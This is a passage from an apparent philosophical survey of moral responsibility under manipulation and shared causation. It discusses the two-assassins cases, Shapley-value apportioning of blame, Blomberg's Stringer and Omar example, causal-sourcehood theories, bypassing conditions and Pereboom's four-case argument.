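| Zimmerman | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Kaiserman | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
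| Chockler and Halpern | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

Three of the four accounts allow both assassins to score 1 in at least one of the cases, which would be impossible if the total were fixed. The accounts also differ less about blame. Neither assassin knew about the other, and each thought his own bullet would be enough. Kaiserman accepts that A may therefore deserve as much blame for killing the hardy victim as he does in One Assassin. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility she could expect to have, given her beliefs, so each assassin scores 1 for blame in both cases.

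### Causes and background conditions

Zimmerman defends his verdict on the hardy victim by pointing out that a bullet never kills by itself. The laws of physics have to hold, nothing can stand between the gun and the victim, and the victim can't be wearing a bulletproof vest. Nobody thinks a lone assassin is less responsible because his bullet needed these conditions. With the hardy victim, A's bullet also needed B's shot, and Zimmerman sees no reason why this additional condition should affect how responsible A is.

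Kaiserman replies that B's shot is a cause of the death, whereas the missing vest is only a background condition. He takes from the philosopher J. L. Mackie the idea that we treat whatever was normal as fixed, such as the oxygen in a forest fire. "Normal" may mean statistically typical, working as designed, or permitted by the relevant rules. People don't usually wear bulletproof vests, so we treat the missing vest as fixed. The presence of a second assassin is not normal, so we treat B's shot as a cause.

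Kaiserman admits that it is hard to say in general which facts belong to the background, and some cases suggest that normality is a poor guide. Suppose a man weakened by illness dies from a bullet wound that a healthy man would have survived. Neither the bullet nor the illness would have killed him alone. Serious illness is neither typical nor a sign of a body working as designed. If we count it as a cause, someone who shoots a sick man is less responsible for the death than someone who shoots a healthy man with a more powerful gun, which seems wrong. If we count it as background, we need a reason to treat the gun that went off by accident on the shelf differently.

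Sometimes the choice of what to treat as fixed depends on a moral opinion. Kaiserman gives the example of an injured person who dies after refusing a blood transfusion on religious grounds. If we think her refusal was proper, we treat it as fixed, and the person who injured her fully caused her death. If we think it was unreasonable, we count it as a cause too, and he only contributed. Two people could therefore agree on everything that happened and still disagree about how responsible he is.

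In Kaiserman's view, this doesn't make causation itself a matter of opinion. Two people on the telephone can disagree about whether "it's raining here" is true because each means a different place by "here". In the same way, people who hold different facts fixed make different claims when they say that one thing caused another, and the truth of each claim depends only on what happened. This is a good defence of causation, but it helps less with responsibility. If we need moral opinions to decide which causal claim is relevant, an attacker's degree of responsibility depends partly on those opinions.

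Bernstein makes a related complaint about theories of causation that rely on norms and expectations. They match our moral judgements about who contributed more, but only because moral judgement is built into them. The degrees of causation they assign therefore can't serve as independent evidence of how responsible someone is.

Zimmerman avoids these difficulties but faces another. If every grain of sand that buries the man in the pit is necessary, Zimmerman treats the million causes of his death as equal, so he apparently has to accept that all million people are fully responsible. Kaiserman can say, more plausibly, that each is about a millionth responsible. He can also answer the problem of the man with a million helpers, because that man contributed to the death through every helper he persuaded as well as through his own grain.

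### Does causing come in degrees?

Zimmerman says that causal contribution "admits of no degrees", which is hard to believe of every case. In Bernstein's examples, two friends lifting a heavy dictionary on to a shelf each do part of the lifting, and when five builders lift a plank, the strongest do more of it than the weakest. But she doubts that any leading theory of causation can provide the degrees of causal contribution that matter for moral responsibility.

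On one theory, a cause passes on something physical, such as energy, to its effect, so a greater cause might be one that passes on more. Bernstein imagines two soldiers who must each press a button to launch a weapon. One presses hers with a finger, and the other dances on his. The dancer supplies more energy, but he isn't more responsible for the launch. In another case, a scientist hoists a weapon onto a launch pad just to test it, and a politician breaks into the control system and fires it by pressing a button. The scientist supplies far more energy than the politician.

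The simplest version of another theory defines a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. An event either meets this condition or doesn't, so causes have no degrees, as Zimmerman says. The philosopher David Lewis later proposed a theory that does allow degrees, based on how much the effect would change if the cause had been slightly different. The scientist is again the greater cause on this theory, because placing the weapon a little differently would have changed the launch more than the politician pressing the button a second earlier.

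Bernstein also distinguishes two ideas of what makes something a greater cause. If causing means producing, each assassin produces all of the death in Two Assassins but only half of it with the hardy victim, as Kaiserman says. If causing means that the outcome depended on the act, each assassin is a greater cause with the hardy victim, as Chockler and Halpern hold. Bernstein supports the idea of dependence with a case in which five soldiers must all press their buttons to launch a weapon at a group of children. Four press, and the fifth saves the children single-handedly by refusing. It would be strange if he had been only a fifth responsible for their deaths had he pressed.

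Whichever idea we choose, responsibility depends on luck. Neither assassin could control whether his victim needed one bullet or two, yet this affects how responsible he is. Bernstein calls this proportionality luck. She considers the answer that the two cases don't differ morally, because the assassins had the same intentions and did the same things. She objects that this disconnects responsibility from how things turn out. Her objection applies to someone who thinks that outcomes don't matter at all, but not to Zimmerman, who can say that an assassin who misses isn't responsible for a death, and that everyone who causes a death causes it to the same degree.

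Failures to act are harder still. In one of Bernstein's cases, Joe needs $800 for his rent. Two friends owe him $500 each and two owe him $300 each, but none of them pays and he loses his home. The friends who owed $500 seem more responsible. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives all four friends 1/2, because for each friend there was another whose repayment would have made that friend's money decisive. The Shapley value fits the intuition better, giving 1/3 to each friend who owed $500 and 1/6 to each who owed $300. So shares that sum to 1 can be useful for comparing people even if responsibility has no fixed total. But the friends who owed more also broke a bigger promise, which could explain why they seem to deserve more blame even if there is no difference in what they caused.

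Sartorio goes further in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, arguing that people can be responsible for outcomes they didn't cause. Suppose that a floodgate closes only if two guards each turn a key, and both stay in bed. The valley would have flooded even if one of them had turned his key. If a cause must make a difference, neither guard's failure caused the flood, but it would be absurd to excuse them both. Kaiserman's definition gives a simpler answer. Either failure was enough to keep the gate open, so each was a complete cause of the flood, like each shot in Two Assassins, and each guard is fully responsible for it.

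## Full blame for a wrong done through another person

The two guards who stayed in bed did not influence each other. But a manipulator causes harm through another person's decision, and if that person decides freely, it is less obvious that the manipulator can be fully to blame.

In a footnote to *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971; reprinted in Watson's *Free Will*, 1982), Harry Frankfurt describes a drug addict who is delighted with his addiction. His craving is irresistible, so he would take the drug whatever he thought of it. But he also wants the craving to move him, and he would try to bring it back if it began to fade. Frankfurt concludes that the addict takes the drug freely and may be morally responsible for taking it.

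Frankfurt then supposes that someone else deliberately made the man an addict. Both of them, he writes, may be "fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug", although neither is solely responsible. He compares them to two people who, unaware of each other, flick separate switches at the same moment, when either switch alone would have turned on the light. Each, he says, is fully responsible for the light going on.

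The switches have the same structure as the two assassins who shoot at once. They help less with the addict, because his choice comes after the other person's act and partly results from it. Nothing in Frankfurt's example suggests that the other person also caused the addict's delight in his addiction, whereas the psychologists gave Sally both the wish to kill and the values by which she approves of it. Watson objects in his introduction that Frankfurt's account can't deal with doubts about where such higher-order attitudes come from, and gives the citizens of *Brave New World* as an example. His objection bears on whether the addict is responsible, but not on whether the person who addicted him is.

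### Stringer and Omar

Blomberg gives the most detailed argument that a person can be fully to blame for a wrong done through someone else. In his main case, Testimony, Stringer wants Mouzone dead and knows that Mouzone murdered someone Omar loved. Omar believes the death was an accidental fall from a balcony. Stringer knows Omar well enough to judge that, if he tells Omar the truth, there is a 0.8 chance that Omar will decide to kill Mouzone and succeed. Stringer tells him. Omar wants revenge but could resist the desire. He freely decides to kill Mouzone and shoots him dead.

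In the comparison case, Lone Killer, Stringer tracks Mouzone down and aims the gun himself. He knows the shot has a 0.8 chance of killing Mouzone, and it does.

Blomberg argues that Stringer deserves the same blame for the killing in both cases. The equal odds matter because, if shooting were more likely to work, the greater risk to Mouzone might explain why Stringer seemed more to blame in Lone Killer. Stringer counts as a manipulator in Testimony, but he doesn't bypass Omar's judgement, since he tells Omar the truth and leaves him to decide what to do.

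In both cases Stringer directly controls very little. In Lone Killer he controls his finger, and in Testimony his lips, tongue and vocal cords. Once he has pulled the trigger he can't call the bullet back, and a bird might fly into its path. Blomberg says that people are "basically" responsible only for what they directly control, such as decisions and bodily movements. He gives five conditions that are together enough for basic responsibility:

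- The agent has direct control over the act, so that he does it freely.
- He knows what he is doing.
- He is aware of its moral significance.
- He is able to feel and understand moral sentiments such as guilt and indignation.
- The desires or values that moved him are his own, and he did not get them through manipulation that bypassed his reasoning.

The agent also deserves blame for the act if it is wrong and shows ill will or a lack of concern towards others or morality.

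Blomberg next extends blame from the movement to its result, using a principle adapted from Sartorio. Suppose that someone is to blame for an act at least partly because he intended it to have a certain result and foresaw that it probably would. If the act does have that result, in roughly the way he intended and foresaw, he is to blame for the result too. This last condition excludes flukes. If Stringer's shot misses and lightning kills Mouzone as he runs away, the principle doesn't imply that Stringer is to blame for the death.

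Stringer meets all these conditions both when he pulls the trigger and when he speaks to Omar. In each case his movement caused Mouzone's death in the way he planned. Blomberg concludes that Stringer is fully to blame in both, whether a bullet or a person who makes up his own mind comes between him and the death. Blomberg need not claim that Stringer killed Mouzone in Testimony, because "kill" may apply only to the person who carries out the killing.

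Omar also meets the conditions, so he too can be fully to blame. They need not be equally to blame, because each man's blame depends on his own attitudes. If Omar kills with a brutality that Stringer had no reason to expect, only Omar is to blame for the brutality. If Stringer hoped for a brutal death and Omar shoots Mouzone painlessly in his sleep, Stringer's hope does not add to his blame for the killing.

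The argument assumes that people can deserve blame for how things turn out. Some philosophers instead hold that we deserve blame only for what we directly control, but they still have little reason to treat the two cases differently, because in both Stringer tried to bring about a death and thought he had a 0.8 chance of success.

The weakest step is the principle that extends blame from an act to its result. Few people would dispute it when a bullet brings about the result. But someone who thinks a free choice makes a difference will want an exception for results that come about through another person's decision, and the principle alone can't rule one out. That opponent still has to explain why a free choice should matter when Stringer's purpose, foresight and chance of success are all the same.

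### How a free choice might matter

One explanation is that nobody can cause another person's free act, so Stringer's words did not cause the killing. Blomberg finds this hard to reconcile with ordinary life. When a stranger asks the way to the station, the question causes the answer, yet nobody thinks the person who answers has lost her freedom.

Even if Omar's choice was undetermined, it could still have a cause. Suppose Stringer poisons Mouzone's food and Omar has the antidote. It is up to Omar whether the poison kills, but if he withholds the antidote, Mouzone dies because of what Stringer did. It is likewise up to Omar whether Stringer's news leads to a killing, but if it does, the news is still a cause.

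On Robert Kane's theory of free will, a person's freedom depends on moments when she is torn between options and could choose either. If the killing had to be a choice of this kind, Stringer could not have put its probability at 0.8. Blomberg replies that the theory requires at most that Omar's desires and values come partly from torn decisions earlier in his life.

David Atenasio holds that one person is responsible for another's act only if she authorized the other to act on her behalf. His view fits a third case, Authority, in which Stringer runs a criminal organization and orders a subordinate, Roland, to kill Mouzone. Blomberg agrees that Stringer is to blame, but thinks his authority matters because it lets him foresee that Roland will obey. Sally never agreed to act for the psychologists. If authorization were necessary, then unless she counts as a mere tool, they would not be responsible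 for her killing George, even if they altered her for that purpose. This seems a good reason to prefer foresight to authorization as the condition for responsibility.

In a fourth case, Deception, the person Omar loved really did fall by accident, but Stringer forges evidence that Mouzone committed murder. Many people who hesitate to blame Stringer for telling the truth will blame him here, and German courts could convict both him and Omar as perpetrators of the same murder. Yet Stringer's purpose and his ability to predict Omar's actions can be the same as in Testimony, but Omar now acts on a lie, which may reduce Omar's blame.

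The idea that this leaves more blame for Stringer assumes, as Blomberg points out, that the amount of blame is fixed. Without that assumption, an opponent needs another reason why Stringer's blame for the death should depend on whether Omar was deceived. Forging evidence is a wrong in itself, which may explain why Stringer seems worse in Deception. But this additional wrong would not show that he is less to blame for the death in Testimony.

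Another objection is that Stringer is responsible for what Omar does, but only in a second-class way. The phrase comes from Mele's discussion of a drunk driver who kills pedestrians. By the time he hits them he can't control the car, so his responsibility for the deaths must come from his earlier decision to drink. Stringer's responsibility for Omar's act also comes from something he did earlier.

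Blomberg replies that the driver seems less guilty than a murderer because he was only reckless. If he had got drunk in order to run people over, he would not seem less guilty for having made the decisive choice hours before the crash. Mele has told Blomberg that he did not mean "second-class" to imply less blame.

The reply also limits what the argument can prove about manipulators. Blomberg thinks that people who recklessly or negligently lead others to do wrong can be to blame for it, but less than fully. If the psychologists altered Sally out of curiosity, when they should have foreseen that somebody might die, he gives no reason to think they are fully to blame for George's death. He does give a reason if they altered her in order to have George killed and expected it to work.

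### The most robust cause

Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias proposed another reason in 2017 why the person in the middle might matter. They think an agent can be fully responsible for an act only if something in her own psychology is its "causal source", meaning the cause with the strongest connection to it. Tierney and Glick, in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, separate two parts of the definition:

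- Reliability: with the circumstances held fixed, one cause is more reliable than another if it allows us to predict the effect for a wider range of changes to the cause.
- Stability: one cause is more stable than another if its connection to the effect holds in a wider range of circumstances.

Suppose Diana planned for Ernie to steal the money in a wallet he finds thirty years later. Bernie, his double, steals as well. Bernie would have done so in rain or sunshine, but perhaps not if something had distracted him. Torek, in *How Manipulation Arguments Mischaracterize Determinism*, repeats Deery and Nahmias's example of an exciting phone call from a sister, which would have distracted Bernie from the wallet. Diana would have foreseen such a call to Ernie and arranged for him to switch his phone off earlier that day.

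Diana's decision therefore leads to the theft in more circumstances than Ernie's own decision does. She is the theft's causal source, and Ernie is less responsible than Bernie, or not responsible at all. No one else planned Bernie's theft, so its source is his own decision.

Unlike the divided view, this theory doesn't make Ernie's responsibility depend on Diana's guilt, since a mad Diana would be just as robust a cause. But it often allows only one party to be fully responsible. In a tie, though, Deery and Nahmias allow that Diana and Ernie may share equal responsibility.

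Blomberg thinks Deery and Nahmias have changed Mele's story. In the original, Diana only makes the zygote and relies on everything else being exactly as she knows it will be. Almost any difference in the circumstances would have broken the chain from her decision to Ernie's act, so by Deery and Nahmias's test, Ernie's own decision is the source of his act and Diana merely got lucky.

Blomberg thinks Diana was lucky only to have the opportunity. Once she saw that this zygote would lead to this act, she settled whether the act would happen by creating the zygote. She knew what the circumstances would be, so her plan did not have to work in any others. The table shows how the two accounts treat the two Dianas, assuming that both are sane and that the act is wrong.

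| What Diana can do | Deery and Nahmias | Blomberg |
|---|---|---|
| Arrange whatever else the plan needs | Diana is the source, and Ernie has reduced responsibility or none | Diana is fully to blame, and Ernie may be too |
| Only make the zygote, knowing exactly what will follow | Ernie is the source, and Diana isn't responsible | Diana is fully to blame, and Ernie may be too |

Someone who kills through a fragile plan can also be a murderer like any other. Blomberg mentions a serial killer who uses absurdly complicated machines like those the cartoonist Rube Goldberg drew. A draught might have spoiled the sequence, but if it works as he planned, nobody would call the death an accident. On this account, robustness matters because it usually makes results easier to foresee, and someone who can foresee the result without it is no less to blame.

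Deery and Nahmias argue in a later paper, *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, that Diana could not know so much in a universe with laws like ours. Nothing travels faster than light, so she could not know about distant events whose effects will reach Ernie before he acts. They compare her to someone who sets up 5,000 dominoes to light a sign 500 seconds after the first one falls. A solar flare leaves the sun as the first domino falls, and its radiation reaches the Earth just in time to disable the switch. The builder could not have known about the flare when he began.

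They are responding to the argument that determinism rules out free will, and their point does little to defend their theory of sources against Blomberg. His principle requires only that the agent foresee a likely result. If Diana expected to succeed with a probability of 0.8, she would be in the same position as Stringer.

Tierney and Glick raise a problem with a case that involves no goddess, in which neither agent's decision is both the more reliable and the more stable cause. A mafia boss hires an assassin, who decides to poison the victim's dinner on a Thursday evening. The assassin's decision seems more reliable, because she could have chosen many other days and methods and the victim would still have died. The boss's decision is more stable, because he is paying the assassin, so a cold or a favourite film on television won't keep her at home, and he can hire someone else if she fails.

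If a source must be ahead in both respects, the murder has no source and nobody is responsible for it, which is absurd. If being ahead in one respect is enough, the boss and the assassin are both sources. But then Ernie would also be a source, because his decision causes the theft as reliably as Diana's does. Deery and Nahmias could no longer distinguish him from Bernie.

They could use stability to decide who is to blame, but Tierney and Glick reply with the example of a car crash. An inattentive driver hits a pothole, and the crash wouldn't have happened without both the pothole and the inattention. The pothole might well be the more stable cause, but that doesn't clear the driver of blame.

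The remaining option is to say that being a source comes in degrees. The boss and the assassin can then both be responsible, which sounds right. But Ernie's connection to his theft is just as strong as Bernie's, so the two are equally responsible, no matter how strong Diana's connection is. Deery and Nahmias could avoid this result by requiring the degrees to sum to 1, so that Diana's would reduce Ernie's. Tierney and Glick object that this conflicts with most philosophical work on responsibility. It would also make the rest of the theory unnecessary, since adding any new cause, however slight, would make Ernie less responsible than Bernie.

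Torek objects to the word "the" in "the causal source", since the strongest source need not be the only one. Torek adds that responsibility usually multiplies when several agents act together towards a goal. This second point fits the boss and the assassin better than Diana and Ernie, who never agreed to act together.

The theory faces a further difficulty in Sally's case. Suppose the psychologists want George dead, alter Sally once and go home. An exciting phone call that afternoon might have saved him, and they had done nothing that would have corrected for it. Sally's decision is then probably the more robust cause, so she is the source and they are not. Now suppose they would have altered her again every night until she killed him. Their decision leads to the killing in more circumstances than hers does, so they become the source. It is hard to see why a backup plan they never used, and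 she knew nothing about, should excuse her. The Shapley value had similar trouble with the spare manipulator.

### The wrong of corrupting someone

Stringer may deserve more blame overall in Testimony than in Lone Killer, because he has also led Omar to become a murderer. Blomberg raises this possibility in one sentence, describing the additional wrong as corrupting another agent by making him blameworthy too, and then sets it aside.

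This would be a second wrong, with its own blame. A killer who robs his victim's body is no more to blame for the death than one who doesn't, but he is also to blame for the theft. Similarly, Stringer's blame for Mouzone's death could be 1 in both cases, and in Testimony he would also be to blame for what he did to Omar. A defender of the divided view could agree, and give the psychologists half the blame for George's death and all the blame for what they did to Sally.

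The seriousness of the second wrong depends on what the manipulator changed. Omar was already a notorious robber inclined to take revenge, and a boss who hires a professional assassin hardly corrupts her. But turning Sally into a killer destroyed what she cared about most. Stringer's use of testimony also makes his case milder, because a friend might have told Omar the same truth out of kindness. If Stringer wronged Omar, he did so by telling him in order to get him to commit murder.

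If the wrong is making someone else blameworthy, it can occur only if that person really is to blame. The more blame Omar deserves for the killing, the more Stringer has wronged him, so in this respect their blame rises together. If Sally has an excuse, the psychologists have not corrupted her in this sense, but they have still invaded her mind and used her to kill a neighbour. In the version where they undo the changes, she presumably also has to live with the memory of having done it. What the psychologists did to her may well be worse than what Stringer did to Omar, whether or not she deserves any blame.

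Blomberg notes that getting someone else to act and acting oneself often call for different skills and efforts, and reveal different virtues and vices. Shooting a man face to face may take a hardness that talking to Omar doesn't, which might make a lone killer seem worse than Stringer. But many people would call Stringer cowardly for leaving Omar to face prison or a bullet from Mouzone's friends. These traits affect what we think of Stringer as a person more than how much blame he deserves for the death.

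The manipulator therefore seems about as blameworthy as a lone killer if he uses someone who was already willing to kill, and more blameworthy if he manipulates someone who would otherwise never have killed. The psychologists are at the most blameworthy end of that range, if they altered Sally in order to have George killed.

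## Why an altered agent may be excused

The psychologists can deserve as much blame as a lone murderer without making Sally any less blameworthy, but she may still have an excuse. A driver who has a sudden stroke at the wheel isn't to blame for the crash that follows, even though no blame has passed to anyone else. Defenders of the excuse view can treat Sally the same way. They need to identify something about her, or about how she came to act, that makes blame unfitting, and they disagree about what that is.

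### Reasons and hypnosis

Kaiserman explains how one person can reduce another's responsibility without taking it over. He uses three versions of a story about a runaway trolley:

- Trolley: The trolley is about to kill ten people. B diverts it to another track, where it kills one man.
- Trolley (Moral Coercion): A wants the man dead. She sends the trolley towards the ten people because she knows that B will divert it.
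- Trolley (Direct Manipulation): A again sends the trolley, but she has hypnotized B beforehand and makes him divert it by hypnotic suggestion. He would have diverted it anyway if she had left him to decide.

Kamm thinks that Jim's responsibility shifts to the captain who makes him the offer, and the same reasoning would shift B's to A in Moral Coercion. Kaiserman disagrees because B acts for the same reason in Moral Coercion as in Trolley, to save ten people although one will die, and responds to it in the same way. If B weren't responsible in Moral Coercion, he wouldn't be responsible in Trolley either, even though nobody there could take over his responsibility. Kaiserman concludes that B is responsible for the man's death in both cases. B may be less responsible than A, who killed the man on purpose, and may well deserve praise for what he did.

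Under hypnosis, B isn't responsible at all. He had a good reason to divert the trolley, but it played no part in what he did, because A's suggestion made him act before he could respond to it. As with Kaiserman's drugged man, the excuse doesn't depend on anyone else's guilt.

Kaiserman then imagines that B isn't especially ethical or especially easy to hypnotize. Neither the chance to save lives nor the suggestion would have moved him to act on its own, but together they do. The more the suggestion contributed, the less B was responding to reasons, so the less responsible he is. A also becomes more responsible, because her act did more to cause the death.

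Kaiserman gives no numbers, but suppose the suggestion contributed 0.7 of what moved B and the reason contributed 0.3. If the suggestion's part rises to 0.9, the reason's part falls to 0.1. These contributions must add up to 1, but A's and B's degrees of responsibility need not. If a fever had clouded B's judgement to the same extent, his part would still be 0.3, and nobody would be responsible for the other 0.7. If A had planted the suggestion as a party trick, with no idea that a trolley was coming, she could not have foreseen the death. She would then be much less responsible for it, and B would be no more responsible than before.

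Threats are harder to classify. If A threatens B with some misfortune unless B kills someone, B may kill because he weighs the threat as a reason, because he panics and stops responding to reasons, or through a mixture of the two. Kaiserman thinks B's responsibility depends heavily on which of these happened, and that we may lack the evidence to tell.

The psychologists changed the values that Sally judged by, but her judgement still guided what she did. This differs from the hypnosis case, where A stopped B's judgement from guiding what B did. Sally also differs from the B who sees ten people in danger. At the moment of the murder, she seems to have been as sensitive to reasons as Chuck was when he killed Don, so if she has an excuse that he lacks, it probably has to come from the way she got her values.

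### Values that bypass judgement

Adults can usually examine a value, endorse or reject it, and keep it or try to lose it. The psychologists bypassed these capacities when they gave Sally new values. Mele, Fischer, and Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers have developed theories on which this kind of bypassing can remove responsibility. Chuck has no such excuse, because he used his capacities to make himself merciless. Natalie has the same excuse as Sally, whether or not anyone else is to blame, because the storm bypassed her judgement just as completely.

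Bypassing alone can't excuse an agent. Advertisements and other people's moods probably change what we want in this way all the time, and we are still responsible for most of what we do. Mele describes Carl, who has vowed not to eat snacks for six months. About once a day, a manipulator flashes a subliminal message that makes him want one. Carl can always resist, but about 5 per cent of the time he gives in. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility depends on whether the urge came from the message or arose in the normal way.

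In 2019, Mele proposed a stricter condition. De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, restates it so that it also covers cases with no manipulator, as Mele intended. An agent isn't directly responsible for an action, meaning responsible otherwise than through something he did earlier, if all of the following are true:

- For years, his values ruled out his even wanting to do anything of that kind.
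- He was responsible for having those values.
- Very recent bypassing, to which he didn't consent and for which he isn't responsible, suddenly and radically changed his values and made the action attractive.
- Because of the change, either he can't bring himself to do anything else, or he can do so only because of other values that the bypassing gave him.

"Can't bring himself" refers to Martin Luther's reported words, "Here I stand, I can do no other". A person in this position sees only one course as acceptable, though his self-control is intact.

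Sally meets the condition if we assume she was responsible for having been so kind. Carl doesn't, because he wanted snacks long before the messages began, and his values didn't change radically. Anyone who meets the condition has an excuse, but someone who doesn't meet it may have one too. Suppose the psychologists had altered a spiteful man who already daydreamed about killing George. He wouldn't meet the condition, because his old values were compatible with the desire, but it doesn't follow that he is fully responsible. So a bypassing theory needs something more to cover people whom a manipulator makes somewhat worse.

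Ernie's case is harder, because Diana did all her work before he had any capacities to bypass. Fischer accepts that Ernie is responsible and Sally is not. Those who think both are innocent need to appeal to something they share, most obviously that each did what somebody else had planned.

### Under someone else's control

De Marco and Cyr call theories that appeal to this feature "manipulator-focused". Gideon Yaffe offered one in 2003. He imagines a manipulator who shuts a person in a dark room from early childhood and conditions him to be docile, so that he will never try to overthrow a certain monarch. Another person suffers the same confinement and conditioning by bad luck. If the unlucky person started to become rebellious, nobody would correct him. The manipulator would notice any such change in his victim and make him docile again, so for the victim, as Yaffe puts it, "fewer lives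 are available".

On a simple reading, this makes the victim's excuse depend on somebody watching her. But if the psychologists had died as soon as they finished with Sally, nobody would have been watching her that afternoon, and her excuse would seem just as good. De Marco and Cyr suggest a possible reply, that a manipulator as capable as Diana can plan for every contingency in advance and doesn't need to watch.

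Another problem comes from a kind of example that Frankfurt devised in 1969. A neuroscientist secretly monitors a man and would make him choose a certain way if he weren't going to do so himself. The man makes that choice unprompted. Fewer lives are available to him too, but many philosophers think he is responsible, since he would have chosen the same way without the monitoring. The natural solution is to excuse a victim only if the manipulator actually did something to them.

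De Marco and Cyr show that this addition leads to a strange result. In their example, Mac is driving to his next victim with a machine that can change a person's values by radio. His truck hits a rumble strip, his coffee cup falls onto the button, and the signal reaches Claudia, a kind woman asleep on a passing bus. She goes home and kills her neighbour Pablo. In one version, Claudia is a stranger to Mac. In another, she is the victim he was driving to, so when he learns what the machine has done, he just waits. The accident changes Claudia in the same way in both versions, but Yaffe's theory, with the addition, seems to excuse her only in the second, where Mac would have changed her himself if the accident hadn't.

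Robyn Repko Waller (2014) holds that someone deserves less blame for an action if another agent intended her to do it and successfully intervened to bring it about, provided that she didn't arrange this herself. Her theory doesn't require anyone to keep watch. On this theory, Sally and Ernie both deserve less blame, and Natalie doesn't. But so does Carl if a friend tells him that he seems cranky and should eat a chocolate bar, and he eats one. Waller says the reduction might be tiny, but De Marco and Cyr object that nothing in her condition explains why Ernie's should be much larger.

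Her theory also makes the excuse depend on what the manipulator intended or foresaw. Suppose that after killing George, Sally realizes that another neighbour, Henry, saw her getting rid of the body, and she kills him too. The psychologists neither intended nor foresaw this second murder, so Waller's condition reduces Sally's blame for George's death but not for Henry's, although both murders came from the values they gave her. De Marco and Cyr raise the same objection against two other theories. Eric Christian Barnes holds that people are fully free only if they could easily have acted in some way that their community had not communicated to them, and he counts Diana as part of Ernie's community. Marcela Herdova thinks that victims lose some or all of their freedom when they become a manipulator's tools. Nobody communicated Henry's murder to Sally or used her as a tool to commit it, so neither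 theory reduces her blame for it.

A bypassing theory can account for Henry's case, because his murder also came from implanted values. The table compares Mele's condition with Waller's. A "no" means only that the condition doesn't excuse the agent, who may still not be fully to blame.

| Case | Excuse on Mele's condition? | Less blame on Waller's condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Sally kills George | Yes | Yes |
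| Sally kills Henry | Yes | No |
| Natalie kills her neighbour | Yes | No |
| Ernie does what Diana planned | No | Yes |
| Carl gives in to an induced urge | No | Yes |

De Marco and Cyr point out that defenders of manipulator-focused theories need not treat responsibility as zero-sum, though these theories can easily sound like the divided view because they excuse someone on the basis of what another person did. Waller requires the manipulator to have intended the action and intervened, but not to be guilty. Diana can do both even if she is mad, so her madness doesn't change Ernie's blame.

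The theories conflict with Kaiserman's Individualism. On Waller's view, Ernie's blame depends partly on Diana's intentions, whereas on Individualism it depends only on facts about Ernie, the outcome and how the two are related. So someone can reject a fixed total of blame without accepting Individualism.

Someone could also accept both kinds of excuse, excusing Natalie because of bypassing and Ernie because of Diana's control. The combined theory would cover more cases, but it would still imply that Carl deserves a little less blame for taking his friend's advice. De Marco and Cyr think every existing theory has some counterintuitive result. They think a greater variety of cases favours bypassing, but they do not think bypassing has fewer problems overall.

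### If nobody deserves blame

Derk Pereboom argues that if Sally has an excuse, so does everyone else in a deterministic universe. He describes four cases in which Professor Plum kills White for selfish reasons:

1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum thinks about what to do. This makes his reasoning strongly selfish, and he decides to kill White.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time.
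3. Plum grew up in a society that instilled the same selfish habits in him.
4. Plum developed the same habits in the ordinary way, in a deterministic universe with no manipulators.

Plum isn't acting on an irresistible desire, and he can take moral reasons into account. Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum isn't responsible in the first case. He then argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that matters, so Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either. Pereboom uses "responsible" to mean that Plum deserves blame just because he knowingly did wrong, whether or not blaming him would do any good. Philosophers call this basic desert.

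The neuroscientists in the first two cases live in the same deterministic universe. Their decision to use Plum also resulted from causes beyond their control, so by Pereboom's reasoning they don't deserve blame in the basic sense either. In the notation for Sally and the psychologists, *s* and *p* are both 0. Plum's innocence therefore doesn't have to leave more blame for the neuroscientists, because the same excuse may apply to them.

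Compatibilists, who think that people can be responsible in a deterministic universe, resist the argument in several ways. Fischer distinguishes the first two cases. He thinks that Plum isn't responsible in the first, because his reasoning, produced by the button, was not his own, but that he can be responsible in the second, where he was programmed at the beginning of life, just as Ernie can be. Michael McKenna starts from the fourth case instead. He argues that an open-minded person has no decisive reason to say that Plum lacks responsibility there, so she should be undecided about it, and if neighbouring cases don't differ, she should be undecided about the first case too. To make this more believable, McKenna mentions people who change radically without foreseeing or controlling it, as some new parents and religious converts report.

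Xiaofei Liu uses a variant of Plum's story against bypassing theories. Plum lives surrounded by random radio signals from a machine that nobody controls, and the signals shape his character and reasoning. Liu argues that a bypassing theorist who excuses Plum has to excuse everyone in a deterministic universe, while one who holds him responsible has to accept that an agent can be responsible even if his judgement has been bypassed.

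De Marco replies that the answer depends on what the signals do. If they transform Plum overnight, as the storm transformed Natalie, he meets Mele's condition. But people in a deterministic universe don't normally go through such a change, so his excuse doesn't extend to them. If the signals only nudge him now and then, he may be no more excused than Carl. This is a good reply to Liu, but it doesn't cover Pereboom's second case, where Plum was programmed before he had any values to replace.

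Another case suggests that Sally's excuse has little to do with determinism. In their survey, De Marco and Cyr describe Paru, a version of Sally who dislikes her twin neighbours, Peter and Pecker. Manipulators change her as the psychologists changed Sally, but her universe isn't deterministic. Until the last moment, she might choose to kill Peter, choose to kill Pecker, or pass out. She kills Peter. If Paru is as innocent as Sally, this kind of indeterminism doesn't restore responsibility. A bypassing theorist can take this as support, but so can a sceptic who thinks that nobody is responsible, whether or not the universe is deterministic.

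### Sally's values as her own

Frankfurt holds that Sally is responsible because she acts wholeheartedly, but Watson raises an objection about where such attitudes come from. In *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, Talbert (2009) reaches Frankfurt's conclusion with an argument that he thinks avoids this objection. Following P. F. Strawson, he takes blame to be a response to the ill will or lack of concern in people's actions towards each other. So, on his view, we should ask whether an agent's action expresses a judgement about how much other people matter.

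This allows Talbert to excuse some victims of manipulation, such as the brainwashed soldiers in the thriller *The Manchurian Candidate*, who carry out instructions without their own values or judgement playing any part. He would also excuse someone with an overwhelming urge that gives her no reason to act. He borrows the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who is oddly disposed to turn on every radio he sees, although he doesn't want to hear anything and sees no point in it. A strong enough implanted urge of that sort could make someone kill without the killing showing what she thinks of her victim.

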